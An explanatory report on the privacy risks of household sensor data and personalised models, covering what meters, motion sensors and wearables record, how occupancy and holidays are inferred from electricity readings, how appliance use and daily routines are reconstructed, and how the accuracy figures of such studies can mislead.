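# Privacy risks of personalised models trained on household sensor data

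## Household sensor data and what a personalised model learns from it

Household sensor data are the time-stamped readings that devices in a home, or on its residents, produce in ordinary use. For example, a motion sensor logs movement in a hallway, an electricity meter logs consumption, and a wristband logs a pulse. Each series of readings is called an activity stream. A single reading rarely looks private, but statistical models can infer things about a person that no sensor recorded directly, such as that the occupant works nights or has begun to sleep badly. A general model learns from many people's data and serves all of them, while a personalised model learns from, or adapts to, one person or household and so comes to contain information about how that household lives.

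Much of the data already exists at national scale. The UK government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports that 75% of British homes had a smart electricity meter at the end of June 2026. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for Ireland at over 80%.

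### What the devices record

The usual passive infrared motion sensors react to a warm body crossing their field of view, and door contacts react when a magnet moves away from a switch. Both record only events, so a log can be empty for hours. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides such logs, timed to the second, from the homes of 56 people with dementia. The sensors covered the hallway, lounge, kitchen, bathroom and front door, and in some homes the fridge. Motion sensors do not identify who moved. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed data from 13 of these participants, warns that a carer's movements may be mixed in with the patient's. Most of that ambiguity goes away when someone lives alone.

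Bed sensors are thin pads under the mattress. The TIHM pad reported a sleep stage, heart rate and breathing rate for every minute that somebody lay on it. Smart plugs sit between the socket and the appliance and report how much power the appliance draws. In the homes studied in *Edge-Optimized Deep Learning & Pattern Recognition Techniques for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025), they reported it every 10 seconds.

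An electricity meter measures a home's total consumption, and how much its readings reveal depends heavily on how often it takes them. Irish meters record one reading every half hour. The *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) holds 15-minute readings from a filtered subset of 2,788 meters. According to the UK government's *Smart meters* (2018), British meters store at least 13 months of half-hourly readings and can also provide a reading every ten seconds to a display or other paired device inside the home.

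Load disaggregation, the splitting of a home's total use into single appliances, normally relies on readings 1 to 6 seconds apart. At half-hourly resolution, a kettle can start and finish inside one interval and be almost undetectable. Large loads that run for a long time can still be detected. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues found substantial electric-car charging in 283 of 2,968 Irish homes, but they needed a questionnaire for the smaller loads. In the one home they used for calibration, their estimates of how consumption divided among nine categories had an average error of 18.08% using the meter alone, 3.34% using the questionnaire alone and 3.17% using both. These errors were measured against an energy supplier's own estimate, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between the meter alone and the other two methods is wide.

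Thermostats attract suspicion more slowly than meters, but their data are in some ways more revealing. The Ecobee data in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) record the temperature setting and furnace-fan running time of 12,257 households at 5-minute intervals, along with each owner's city, number of occupants and home size. An earlier study of donated Ecobee data, *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), also used readings from the thermostats' motion sensors and their automatic switches between "home" and "away".

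Wristbands take readings more often than the other sensors. *Pixel Watch* (Roggen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Pixel Watch 2 processes its optical and motion signals at 25 readings a second and produces a heart rate every second. In *Multi-site PPG* (2026), 20 volunteers wore earrings, rings, watches and necklaces that recorded pulse and acceleration 100 times a second.

### From readings to activities

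A model cannot do much with a single reading, so software first cuts the stream into windows. For a wristband, these have a fixed length, commonly a few seconds. Fixed lengths work poorly for motion and door sensors because many windows would be empty. Vicini, Rudorfer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual alternative in *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition*. Each new event closes a window containing a fixed number of the most recent events, and the window is labelled with the activity under way at that moment.

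The software then turns each window into a list of numbers, which in the simplest version counts how often each sensor fired. A classifier compares the list with labelled examples and returns an activity such as cooking, bathing or sleeping. Vicini and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past windows and takes their most common label. Adding the hour and the day of the week to one standard version of the list raised its accuracy in one single-person flat from 57.7% to 63.8%.

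### How a general model becomes a personalised one

General models of movement do poorly on some new users because people differ in gait and build and wear their devices differently. In *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025), adapting the model to the individual wearer raised accuracy by 3.70%, 3.73% and 17.38% on three datasets.

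Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on one person's data. The first layers that a neural network applies to its input tend to hold patterns common to everybody, so developers usually freeze those and retrain the later ones. *STELLA* (2026) retrained only the component that translates sensor signals for a frozen language model. This raised F1 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) from 70.79% to 93.33% for the wearers on whom the general version performed worst, so most wearers would presumably gain less.

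Adding a personal layer to a general model leaves the general model unchanged. Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, trained a general model on the campus movements of 200 students to predict where a person would go next. For each of 100 other students, they froze this model, inserted one new layer before the output, and trained that layer on the student's own history. Nihalchandani, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Federated Sparse Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models*, fit a general forecasting model to the meter data of individual buildings in a similar way, and note that an adapter shared by all buildings can suppress patterns specific to one. Personalising a model this way concentrates whatever distinguishes one person from others in a small layer that can be separated from the rest of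 the model.

A stored profile can personalise a model without changing its weights. The wearable assistant in *Affective Agent* (2026) keeps the user's schedule, memories and preferences in a compact file on the device. Its language model retains nothing between calls, so it reads the file each time. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) stores encoded samples of the wearer's past signals and looks up those most similar to the current ones. With 15 volunteers, this raised accuracy by 3.92% over a model without personalisation, and nobody had to label the wearer's data.

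A profile can also be a handful of averages. Burzer, Beigl and Riedel (2026), in *BayaHAR*, represent each activity by the mean position of its windows in the model's internal space, and give a new window the label of the nearest mean. To adapt, they combine the population's mean *m₀* with the wearer's own mean *m₁* from *n* windows, each weighted by how little it varies (*s₀²* and *s₁²* are the variances):

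*m* = (*m₀*/*s₀²* + *n·m₁*/*s₁²*) / (1/*s₀²* + *n*/*s₁²*)

With a single window, the method sets the two variances equal, so the result is halfway between the crowd's value and the individual's. More windows, or more consistent ones, move it closer to the individual's value. Three seconds of data per activity raised F1 by 2.76 to 33.44 percentage points across four datasets.

A personal baseline is a statistical description of what is normal for one person, used to flag changes. Mou and colleagues fitted a model to 10 days of one participant's sleep, movement and vital signs, used it to check whether day 11 was unusual, then moved the 10-day window forward a day and repeated the process.

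### An example household

Consider an invented resident who lives alone with a contact on the front door, a motion sensor in the hall, a smart plug on the kettle, a pad under the mattress and a wristband. The kit is ordinary. Researchers installed most of the same devices for patients after brain injury in *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury*. Here are six of the lines it logs on one Tuesday:

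| Time | Device | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 03:14:08 | Bed pad | Bed empty |
| 06:49:31 | Bed pad | Bed empty |
| 06:55:10 | Kettle plug | 2,870 watts |
| 08:04:52 | Hall motion | Movement |
| 08:05:20 | Front door | Open |
| 08:19:00 | Wristband | Heart rate 104, 112 steps in the last minute |

A person can read a morning out of this without any model: up once in the night, awake before seven, tea, out by five past eight and walking briskly a quarter of an hour later. One Tuesday shows nothing about habit, though. Four weeks do. The software treats the resident as out when the door opens and no indoor sensor fires until it opens again. It then counts, over 20 weekdays, how often the resident was home at each hour:

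| Weekday time | 03:30 | 07:30 | 08:30 | 10:30 | 13:30 | 17:30 | 18:30 | 21:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being home | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The resident's mean weekday wake time is 06:52, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 9 minutes. Over 28 nights, the resident did not get up on 5, got up once on 15 and got up twice on 8, a mean of 1.1 bed exits per night with a standard deviation of 0.7.

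If the resident gets up at 07:40, that is 48 minutes late and more than five standard deviations from this person's mean, so any sensibly set alert would trigger. The same time would be unremarkable in a population that wakes around 07:00 with a standard deviation of 90 minutes. The baseline does not explain the change, which might be due to illness, a day off or a fault in the pad.

*An IMU Dataset for Human Activity Recognition to Support Independent Living* (2026) calls motion sensors "inherently privacy-preserving" because they capture no sound or picture. That description fits the readings well but the two tables above poorly. Jourdan (2021), in *Privacy and transparency in learning systems for healthcare*, starts instead from the concern that someone who obtains motion data from a wearable can work out whose it is.

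### Three routes of exposure

Information about the resident can escape through the stream, through the model's outputs, or through the model itself and the updates that train it.

The sensor stream is the obvious route by which private information can leak, and more parties hold it than residents tend to expect. *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health* (Bettini, Moradbeikie and Civitarese, 2025) describes which parties held which data in a project that equipped the homes of 18 patients. Analysts at the University of Milan received sensor readings labelled with a code instead of a name. Installers knew names and addresses but had no access to the readings. The makers of the smartwatch, sleep sensor and toothbrush had both names and readings, because their apps sent raw data to the company's cloud and required a name and email address to register.

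Outputs are anything the model returns, such as an "away" status, a late-waking alert on a relative's phone, or an answer from a home assistant built on a language model. A relative who receives the alert learns about the resident's sleep without seeing the log. Outputs can also be used to infer information they don't state. Atrey and colleagues showed that a service provider could recover places a student had been earlier just by querying that student's personalised model. This is model inversion, the use of a model's outputs to work out private inputs or training data. The study used data from campus Wi-Fi, not from homes.

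People forget that the model itself can leak private information. Anyone who copies the example household's baseline gets the probability table and the wake time in a few dozen numbers, which remain after the log is deleted. Federated learning trains a shared model by sending model updates from each home instead of raw data, so the sensor stream stays indoors, but the updates are still computed from it. Protection has to match the route by which information leaks. Encryption protects a stream in transit but doesn't prevent an alert from going to the wrong relative. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases, can apply to outputs, models and updates.

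### How to score an inference

Suppose somebody tries to infer whether the example home is empty during each of the 168 hours in a week. The home is empty for 56 hours and occupied for 112. The method correctly flags 42 of the empty hours as empty and wrongly flags 7 of the occupied ones.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (42 + 105)/168, or 87.5%. Always giving the most common answer, "occupied", would score 66.7% without using any sensor data. This score is called the majority guess, and the advantage over it is 20.8 percentage points.

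In the datasets of Vicini and colleagues, between 46.4% and 49.5% of events were labelled "Other". The simplest method they tested reached 50.2% accuracy in one flat, about the same as a program that always answered "Other".

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so a common class does not outweigh a rare one. The method correctly classifies 75% of the empty hours and 93.75% of the occupied ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84.4%. With two classes, always guessing the more common class gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

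F1 measures performance on one class at a time. Precision is the share of flagged hours that were empty (42 of 49), and recall is the share of empty hours that the method flagged (42 of 56). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. With several activities, macro F1 gives each class's F1 score equal weight. Weighted F1 weights each score by class size, so it can be high even when the method fails on rare activities.

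Any average measure of an attack's success is misleading when the attacker needs to be right about particular people. For example, an attack might try to tell whether a given person's data helped to train a model, using a test set in which half the people's data did. If it identifies 4% of all the people tested with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, its accuracy is 52%, which looks harmless even though the privacy of the people in that 4% is completely breached. The better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of real cases the attack catches when it may wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of the others. The false-positive rate needs to be low because real searches are large. Across 100,000 homes, a 5% rate produces about 5,000 wrong matches, and a 0.1% rate about 100.

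## Detecting when a home is occupied or empty

Occupancy detection means inferring whether anybody is at home at a given moment. Engineers developed it mainly to reduce heating and air conditioning in empty buildings. Motion sensors and door contacts record presence almost directly, as the example household showed. An electricity meter is less direct, but most homes already have one, so much of the research tries to infer presence from total electricity consumption alone.

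### From a load curve to a schedule

Part of a home's electricity use continues whether or not anyone is in, because fridges, heaters and air conditioners run on automatic controls. The rest comes from people switching things on. Chen, Barker and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Intrusive Occupancy Monitoring using Smart Meters*, fitted two homes with extra sensors to see how often this happens. In one of them, the occupants used a switch, an appliance or a similar control 7,765 times in 71 days, about ten times per hour that somebody was home. On one day, however, automatic loads accounted for 56% of that home's consumption and swung between 47 and 1,413 watts, so a rule that equates high consumption with presence would often be wrong.

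As with other activity streams, the software first summarises each interval of the curve in a few numbers, usually the mean, the standard deviation and the range between the lowest and highest reading. Many methods also count on/off changes, which are jumps large enough to suggest that somebody switched an appliance. In an empty home where only a fridge cycles, drawing 90 watts for ten minutes and 190 for five, the mean over 15 minutes is 123 watts and the range is 100. If somebody boils the example household's 2,870-watt kettle for two minutes, the mean rises to 506 watts and the range to 2,870. Over a whole hour, the same kettle raises the mean only from 123 to 219 watts, so longer intervals make detection harder.

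A classifier then labels each interval as occupied or empty. Chen and colleagues did this without labelled examples. Their method marks a home as occupied when the mean, standard deviation or range of its power use over the previous 15 minutes exceeds that statistic's highest value between 1 and 4 a.m. the night before, when only automatic loads should be running. It also counts gaps of up to an hour between detections as occupied. Because sleeping people use few appliances, it treats a home as occupied all night if anyone was there in the evening, which fails for night workers. The researchers also tried fixed thresholds, but these worked poorly over long periods because the background loads changed.

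The last step smooths the occupancy estimates over time. A single half-hour of low consumption in the middle of an evening probably means that someone is at home reading. A hidden Markov model accounts for this by treating the home as either occupied or empty, two states that the meter cannot observe. Each state has its own distribution of consumption readings, and the home has a small fixed probability of changing state from one interval to the next. The software looks for the sequence of states that best explains the whole series of readings.

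Becker and Kleiminger (2018), in *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements*, set up a model that detects occupancy without any labelled data. They assumed that the home is empty for nine hours each day, with one departure and one return. A day then has 18 empty half-hours and 30 occupied ones, so the chance of returning in any empty half-hour is 1/18 and the chance of leaving in any occupied one is 1/30. To get the distributions of readings for empty and occupied periods, they split the home's own readings at their mean and assigned the lower ones to "empty".

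Suppose that a quiet half-hour is six times as likely in an empty home as in an occupied one. Judged alone, each quiet half-hour looks empty. An absence in the middle of an evening also needs a departure and a return, however, which together have a probability of 1/30 × 1/18, or 1/540. Three quiet half-hours in a row multiply the odds of an absence by 6³ = 216, which is too little to outweigh 540, so the model keeps the home occupied. Four multiply them by 1,296, and the model marks a two-hour absence. (Including the probabilities of staying in the same state shifts these figures slightly and leaves the result unchanged.)

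### Why accuracy misleads

In a home that is occupied 75% of the time, a classifier with an accuracy of 85% adds only ten points to the majority guess, and one with 73% seems to add nothing. Chen and colleagues met the second case in a spring week in one of their two homes, which they call Home A. They checked the method against the locations of the occupants' phones, and the time divided as follows:

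| | Somebody was home | Nobody was home |
|---|---|---|
| Method answered "home" | 52.09% | 3.52% |
| Method answered "empty" | 23.21% | 21.18% |

The method's accuracy is 52.09 + 21.18 = 73.27%, slightly below the 75.30% achieved by always guessing that the home is occupied. But it correctly identified 52.09/75.30 = 69.2% of the occupied time and 21.18/24.70 = 85.7% of the empty time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 77.5%, against 50% for always guessing "occupied", which shows that the meter data does contain information about occupancy.

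Balanced accuracy does not settle how useful the result would be to somebody looking for an empty home, such as a burglar. What matters to that person is precision. In this week the answer "empty" was right for 21.18 of every 44.39 hours in which the method gave it, or 47.7%. The same sums for all three weeks that Chen and colleagues tested come out like this:

| Home and week | Majority guess | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | "Empty" answers that were right |
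|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home B, summer | 74.6% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 74.3% |
| Home A, summer | 83.7% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 41.8% |
| Home A, spring | 75.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 47.7% |

The same method was quite informative in one home but mediocre in the other, where the occupants kept pets and were less likely to switch off the air conditioning when they went out. For Home A's summer week, using the night's average as the threshold instead of its maximum raised accuracy to 90.4%, but the researchers found this by comparing the results with the true occupancy, which an outsider could not do. They also tried load disaggregation as a first step, but its best accuracy was only about one point above the majority guess.

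In the other early benchmark, from Switzerland, Kleiminger, Beckel and Staake (2013) collected about eight months of detailed electricity consumption data from five households, along with a record of when people were in. Their paper, *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data*, reported detecting occupancy with an accuracy above 80%. In 2015, Kleiminger, Beckel and Santini extended the work to 35 features per interval, including on/off changes, and reached accuracies between 83% and 94%. These results are less impressive than they look because four of the five homes were occupied nearly all the time. When Becker and Kleiminger tested trained classifiers on the same homes, the results were often almost the same as always predicting "occupied".

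Newer models have scored higher. *ABODE-Net* (2022), a neural network that reads the raw meter data along with the time of day, averaged 91.8% accuracy on the data of Chen and colleagues. A simpler neural network reached 89.4% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 85.9%. The data set covers only three home-weeks, so the 2.4-point gap between the two networks is weak evidence that one design is better. *Evaluating Smart Home Privacy* (Mohanty, Papadopoulos and Schindelhauer, 2025) reports more than 95% on every measure it used when a classifier had access to a household's unencrypted data.

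### Half-hourly readings

Utilities rarely hold minute-by-minute data, so results on coarser readings matter more for privacy. Becker and Kleiminger reduced three public data sets to one reading every half hour and found that occupancy detection worked about as well as on the detailed originals. Their hidden Markov model performed clearly worse only on the Swiss homes. So coarse readings do not reliably hide when a home is empty, even though they hide the use of a kettle.

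Rounding in smart meter data hampers occupancy detection more than the long interval between readings does. *Actual Consumption Estimation Algorithm for Occupancy Detection using Low Resolution Smart Meter Data* (Hattori and Shinohara, 2017) studies the data that Japanese power companies receive, which has one reading every 30 minutes in steps of 100 watt-hours. The meter carries any remainder over to the next reading, so an empty home that uses 50 watt-hours per half-hour produces alternating readings of 0 and 100, which look like somebody switching things on and off. The true cumulative consumption must lie between the reported total and that total plus 100 watt-hours. The paper removes most of the rounding effect by drawing the shortest line that stays within this band and estimating consumption from it.

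They tested the idea on the five Swiss homes between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., when about 20% of the hours were empty and the majority guess would score about 80%:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Empty hours found |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute readings | 92.5% | 77.1% |
| Half-hourly, rounded to 100 Wh | 86.1% | 62.3% |
| Half-hourly, after reconstruction | 91.7% | 75.2% |

The reconstruction recovered nearly everything that rounding had removed. Balanced accuracy works out at about 77% before reconstruction and 85% after. The result is a weaker measure of what can be inferred from meter readings because the classifier also used other information. With the rounded readings, the hour of day and the outdoor temperature made up more than half of the weight the classifier gave to its inputs, so it was partly learning when these households usually go out. It also received each household's identity,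 so it had already seen labelled data from every home it was tested on.

Hourly smart meter readings are also enough to detect occupancy. Liang and Wang (2023), in *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*, report an accuracy of nearly 92%. They present meter data as a way to detect occupancy without raising privacy concerns. Using a meter does avoid the need for a camera, but the prediction still reveals whether the home is empty, which is itself private information.

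### Days away

In *Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-resolution Smart Metering Data*, Eibl, Burkhart and Engel (2018) looked for holidays, meaning whole days with nobody home, in the 15-minute readings of 869 Austrian households over 395 days. They started from a rule by Chen and colleagues that counts a day as a holiday if no reading between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. exceeds the highest reading between 1 and 4 a.m.

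This rule misses many real holidays because it compares the highest of 68 daytime readings with the highest of only 12 readings from the night-time reference period. If the readings in an empty home vary only at random, the highest of all 80 falls in the daytime 85% of the time, and the rule then classifies the home as occupied. With a tolerance of 0.1 kilowatts added to the night's maximum, the rule detected many more holidays.

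The third method trained a separate classifier for each household to tell its night readings from its day readings. If a date's day and night readings both look like the household's typical night, the date is probably a holiday. Overall, this method found about as many holidays as the rule with the tolerance, but the two disagreed greatly for some households. Nobody had recorded when these families were away, so the study could not show which method was right. Detected holidays peaked in summer, as expected, although seasonal equipment such as heating and pool pumps could produce part of this pattern.

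When the same researchers later checked the approach by eye, they found numerous households where its assumptions fail (*Insights into Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-Resolution Smart Metering Data*, Eibl, Burkhart and Engel, 2019). They replaced it with a simple rule that needs some manual adjustment for each home. A long absence from a home with low, steady background consumption is easy to see on a chart, but automatic detection across a whole region was still unreliable in this work. Even an unreliable list could help identify illegal second residences, since the 2018 paper suggests that homes with very many apparent holidays could be candidates.

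### Climate and sound

People warm and humidify indoor air and breathe out carbon dioxide, so climate sensors reveal presence too. In 2016 and 2017, 36 volunteers took turns in three office-like rooms while sensors logged temperature and relative humidity every few seconds. A simple classifier distinguished occupied three-minute periods from empty ones with 66.8% to 93.5% accuracy, depending on the room and the sensor's position. The test set held equal numbers of both, so guessing would score 50%. The sessions were short and the windows were closed, which makes occupancy easier to detect than in ordinary life.

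Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings*, studied student flats in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. They trained three models on 19 months of data from one flat, Apartment 2, and tested them on a later four-month period there. All three had an accuracy between 81.8% and 84.1%. Carbon dioxide was the most important input. Without it, one model predicted "occupied" every time, so its accuracy was 60.3%, the share of time that somebody was in. The better of the other two reached 71.2%.

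Sound is a weaker signal. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) used recordings from six homes in Boulder, Colorado, for which only the loudness over time had been released. Each home was loudest in the ten minutes after an arrival and before a departure, with long quiet stretches in between, and the labels included nights, when occupants are mostly silent. Loudness alone was a poor guide to occupancy. The probability that a random occupied moment was louder than a random empty one ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 across the six homes, and in two it was below the 0.5 expected by chance.

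A model that also used the preceding hours did better. Chae and Son trained on five homes and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 67.8%, while simpler models with hand-chosen features reached about 65%. With only one labelled day from each training home, the best score was 61.6%. These scores are modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and they indicate what an outsider could learn about a home that contributed no labels.

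### Transfer to unseen homes

Models trained on the other signals also usually lose accuracy in a new home. When Farjadnia and colleagues applied their models to a second flat in the same building, the accuracy of the simplest one, a logistic regression, fell from 84.1% to 70.7%, and a second model fell to 70.6%. They report that the third, a neural network with a memory of earlier readings, kept its full accuracy of 83.3%, and conclude that it transfers best. That conclusion is doubtful because all four of the network's scores for the second flat match its scores for the first to the fourth decimal place. Those scores imply that the second flat was occupied 60% of the time, as the first was, while the other two models' scores imply 52%. The most likely explanation is that somebody copied the wrong row into the table.

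In the experiments with volunteers, classifiers trained in one room mostly did no better than chance in another. Models trained on climate data largely learn the size and ventilation of the space. The tenants of Apartment 2 changed about once a year, and the models still worked on the later data, which suggests they had fitted the flat more than any one resident.

Because occupancy models transfer poorly between homes, somebody who holds only other people's labelled data will make many mistakes about a new home. Personalising the model by calibrating it on that home should remove a good part of them. A thermostat's "away" setting, a door contact or a phone's location would each provide the necessary labels over a few ordinary weeks, without a survey.

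Some calibration needs no labels. Chen and colleagues took their thresholds from the same home's previous night, and the Austrian holiday classifier learned each household's typical night from that household's readings. Anyone who receives the readings can compute these personal baselines. Unlabelled data do not always help, though. When Chae and Son had their model first learn from the test home's unlabelled recordings, its balanced accuracy was 67.3%, no better than without them. Their method had already scaled each home's loudness to its typical level, which may have left little to gain.

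### Empty now and empty next Tuesday

Occupancy detection shows whether a home was empty when the readings were taken, so anyone who wants to act on it needs the readings soon afterwards. Half-hourly data that reach a company the next day show only whether the home was empty the day before.

Prediction estimates when the home will be empty, and it needs no live access. Researchers treat it separately from detection. Farjadnia and colleagues cite Li and Dong, who forecast occupancy a short time ahead in four houses in 2017, and Huchuk and colleagues, who compared forecasting models on data from connected thermostats in 2019. The simplest forecast is a table of how often the resident was home at each time in the past. The example household's table gives a probability of 0.10 that the resident is home at 10:30 on a weekday. Anyone with the table can predict that the home will be empty at that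 time next Tuesday, with a 90% chance of being right if the routine continues.

Even a weak detector can produce a table of the hours when a home is usually empty, because repetition averages out many of the errors. In Home A's spring week, the method recognised 85.7% of the empty time but also marked 30.8% of the occupied time as empty. Suppose a home is empty on 90% of weekdays at one hour and on 10% at another. With those error rates, the method would mark the home as empty on about 80% of weekdays at the first hour and 36% at the second. Over four weeks, that is roughly 16 days out of 20 against 7, which is a clear difference. This assumes that errors are equally likely at every hour. In practice they cluster in quiet periods such as late evening, so some hours would look emptier than they are. For the middle of a working day, a month of these results is likely to give a fair picture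 of the schedule.

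## Reconstructing daily routines and preferences

Occupancy detection shows when somebody is home, but not what they do there. A routine is a set of activities that recur in roughly the same order at roughly the same times, such as getting up, making breakfast and leaving for work. Software reconstructs a routine by turning sensor readings into events, grouping the events into activities, and counting when the activities occur over many days. If the software misidentifies an appliance, the error carries through to the reconstructed routine.

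### Splitting the total into appliances

Load disaggregation starts from a simple equation. At any moment, a home's total power *P* is the sum of what its *M* appliances draw, plus a remainder *g*:

*P* = *p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_M* + *g*

The task is to find the appliance values whose sum comes closest to the reading, which is difficult because many values have to be estimated from one number. The reading also includes noise, *g*, which usually comes from unlisted devices. Schirmer and Mporas call this "ghost" power in *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents' Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*.

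Suppose that the example household has a fridge that draws 90 watts, a television (110), a toaster (900) and the 2,870-watt kettle, and that each is either on or off. That gives 16 possible combinations. At 06:55:00 the meter reads 92 watts. The fridge alone is the best match, 2 watts away. Ten seconds later the meter reads 2,974 watts, and four combinations come close:

| Appliances on | Sum | Distance from 2,974 watts |
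|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2,870 | 104 |
| Kettle and fridge | 2,960 | 14 |
| Kettle and television | 2,980 | 6 |
| Kettle, fridge and television | 3,070 | 96 |

Combinatorial optimisation fits each reading separately, and the best fit here is the kettle and the television. This is almost certainly wrong, because the fridge would have had to stop and the television start in the same ten seconds as the kettle. Edge detection, an older method, uses the change between readings instead. The increase here is 2,882 watts, and the kettle is the only appliance that draws close to that much power.

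A factorial hidden Markov model applies the method used for occupancy to each appliance separately, with on and off as the hidden states. If the probability of switching between readings is 1 in 100 and readings scatter around the appliances' true total with a standard deviation of 15 watts, the television explanation fits the second reading better and is about 1.4 times as likely on that evidence. But it needs two extra switches, each 99 times less likely than no switch, so the fridge explanation is about 99²/1.4, or 7,000, times as likely overall.

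Working out each appliance's consumption from the total is harder in real homes, because twenty on/off appliances already allow more than a million combinations and a washing machine draws different amounts of power as it heats, turns and spins. Neural networks learn the pattern of an appliance's consumption over time from training data that pair the home's total with the appliance's own readings. A sequence-to-sequence network takes a stretch of the total and estimates the appliance's consumption over the same stretch. A sequence-to-point network estimates only the value at the midpoint, then moves forward one reading and repeats.

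Published accuracies for these networks can be misleading because most appliances are off nearly all day, so a program that always answered "off" would also score very high. Schirmer and Mporas trained two networks on the first half of the readings from one house, tested them on the second half, and report average accuracies of 97.4% and 97.1%. Both networks had an accuracy of 99.57% and an F1 of 99.35% for the stove, and 98.99% and 98.49% for the dishwasher. If F1 is weighted by class size, always answering "off" would produce exactly these scores, so the networks probably never detected either appliance. Lighting is a fairer test because people use it for hours a day, and there the two networks reached 91.6% and 87.5%.

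### From appliances to activities

Most early systems inferred activities from appliance use with hand-written rules, such as one that labels a kettle followed by a toaster as breakfast. Writing these rules requires knowing which appliances the home contains and how people in that region tend to use them. In *Device-Free User Activity Detection using Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Reinhardt and Klemenjak (2020) instead trained disaggregation algorithms on the combined consumption of all the appliances used in an activity, as if breakfast were one appliance.

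They found no public data set that recorded a home's total consumption, the consumption of each appliance and the residents' activities, so they simulated 180 days in a one-person home, with a reading every 10 seconds and each of nine activities occurring once a day. They trained the algorithms on 144 days and tested them on the other 36. The table gives F1 scores for laundry and the six activities that require a person to do more than load a machine. The third column gives the score of a program that always answers "yes", calculated from the activities' average durations.

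| Activity | Average duration | Always "yes" | Hidden Markov model | Sequence-to-point network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing breakfast | 17 min | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cooking dinner | 41 min | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Heating a meal | 4 min | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Vacuuming | 12 min | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Washing laundry | 191 min | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Ironing with television or radio | 113 min | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
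| Watching television | 156 min | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The hidden Markov model did worse than always answering "yes" on the last two activities. The neural network did well on most of them and usually detected even a four-minute use of the microwave. It was less reliable for appliances that draw little power or run in short bursts, such as a radio or a bread cutter.

The low score for watching television understates the privacy risk, because the network detected the television itself with an F1 of 0.97. The activity scored lower because the network missed the DVD player sometimes used with it, and because the television was also on during some of the ironing. Anyone who wants to know when the resident watches television can rely on the network's detections of the television alone.

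These results probably still overstate the method's performance. The simulated resident vacuums every day, and the training and test data come from the same simulated home. Repeating this on a real household would require either recordings of that household's activities or a model trained elsewhere. The half-hourly readings that utilities usually hold are also 180 times coarser than the simulated ones.

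### Order and timing from motion and door sensors

Motion and door sensors record where somebody moved rather than what they switched on. Software can reconstruct routines from these raw events, or from activities that a classifier has labelled, by counting how often each one happens and tracking when it starts and what tends to follow it.

Suppose that in the example household the kettle ran before 07:30 on 18 of 20 weekdays, and that the front door opened around eight on 16 of those 18. Data miners call the share of days with both events the support of the pair, here 16/20 or 80%. The confidence of the rule "kettle, then departure" is 16/18, or 89%. But if the door opened around eight on 17 of the 20 days in total, predicting a departure every weekday would be right 85% of the time, so knowing that the kettle ran adds only four percentage points. Many of the rules that data-mining software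 finds add similarly little, so the timing of an event often reveals more than its place in a sequence.

Lee, Lin and Owe (2019), in *PDS*, reconstructed routines without labels or a floor plan. They replayed six days of logs from each of two real American homes with older residents, simulating someone intercepting readable sensor messages. One home, Milan, belonged to a woman with a dog, and the other, Tulum, to a couple.

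The software first groups sensor events into movements, which are runs of at least 40 seconds with no gap longer than 10 seconds. It then counts how often each pair of sensors fires in succession, and treats pairs with above-average counts as neighbours. It assumes that people are in their bedrooms between 2 and 6 a.m. and in the kitchen or dining room between 6 and 7 p.m. The Milan log held only four movements in the early-morning hours of the six days. Five sensors appeared together in two of the four, which met the required 50%, and the software added a sixth because it neighboured at least half of the five. All six were in the bedroom.

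The researchers report 97.5% accuracy for Milan and 96.7% for Tulum, but these figures are for the map of neighbouring sensors, not the routines. Always answering "not neighbours" would also score highly, because most pairs of sensors are not neighbours. Milan's 31 sensors form 930 ordered pairs, so if each sensor had four neighbours, that answer would be right 86.7% of the time.

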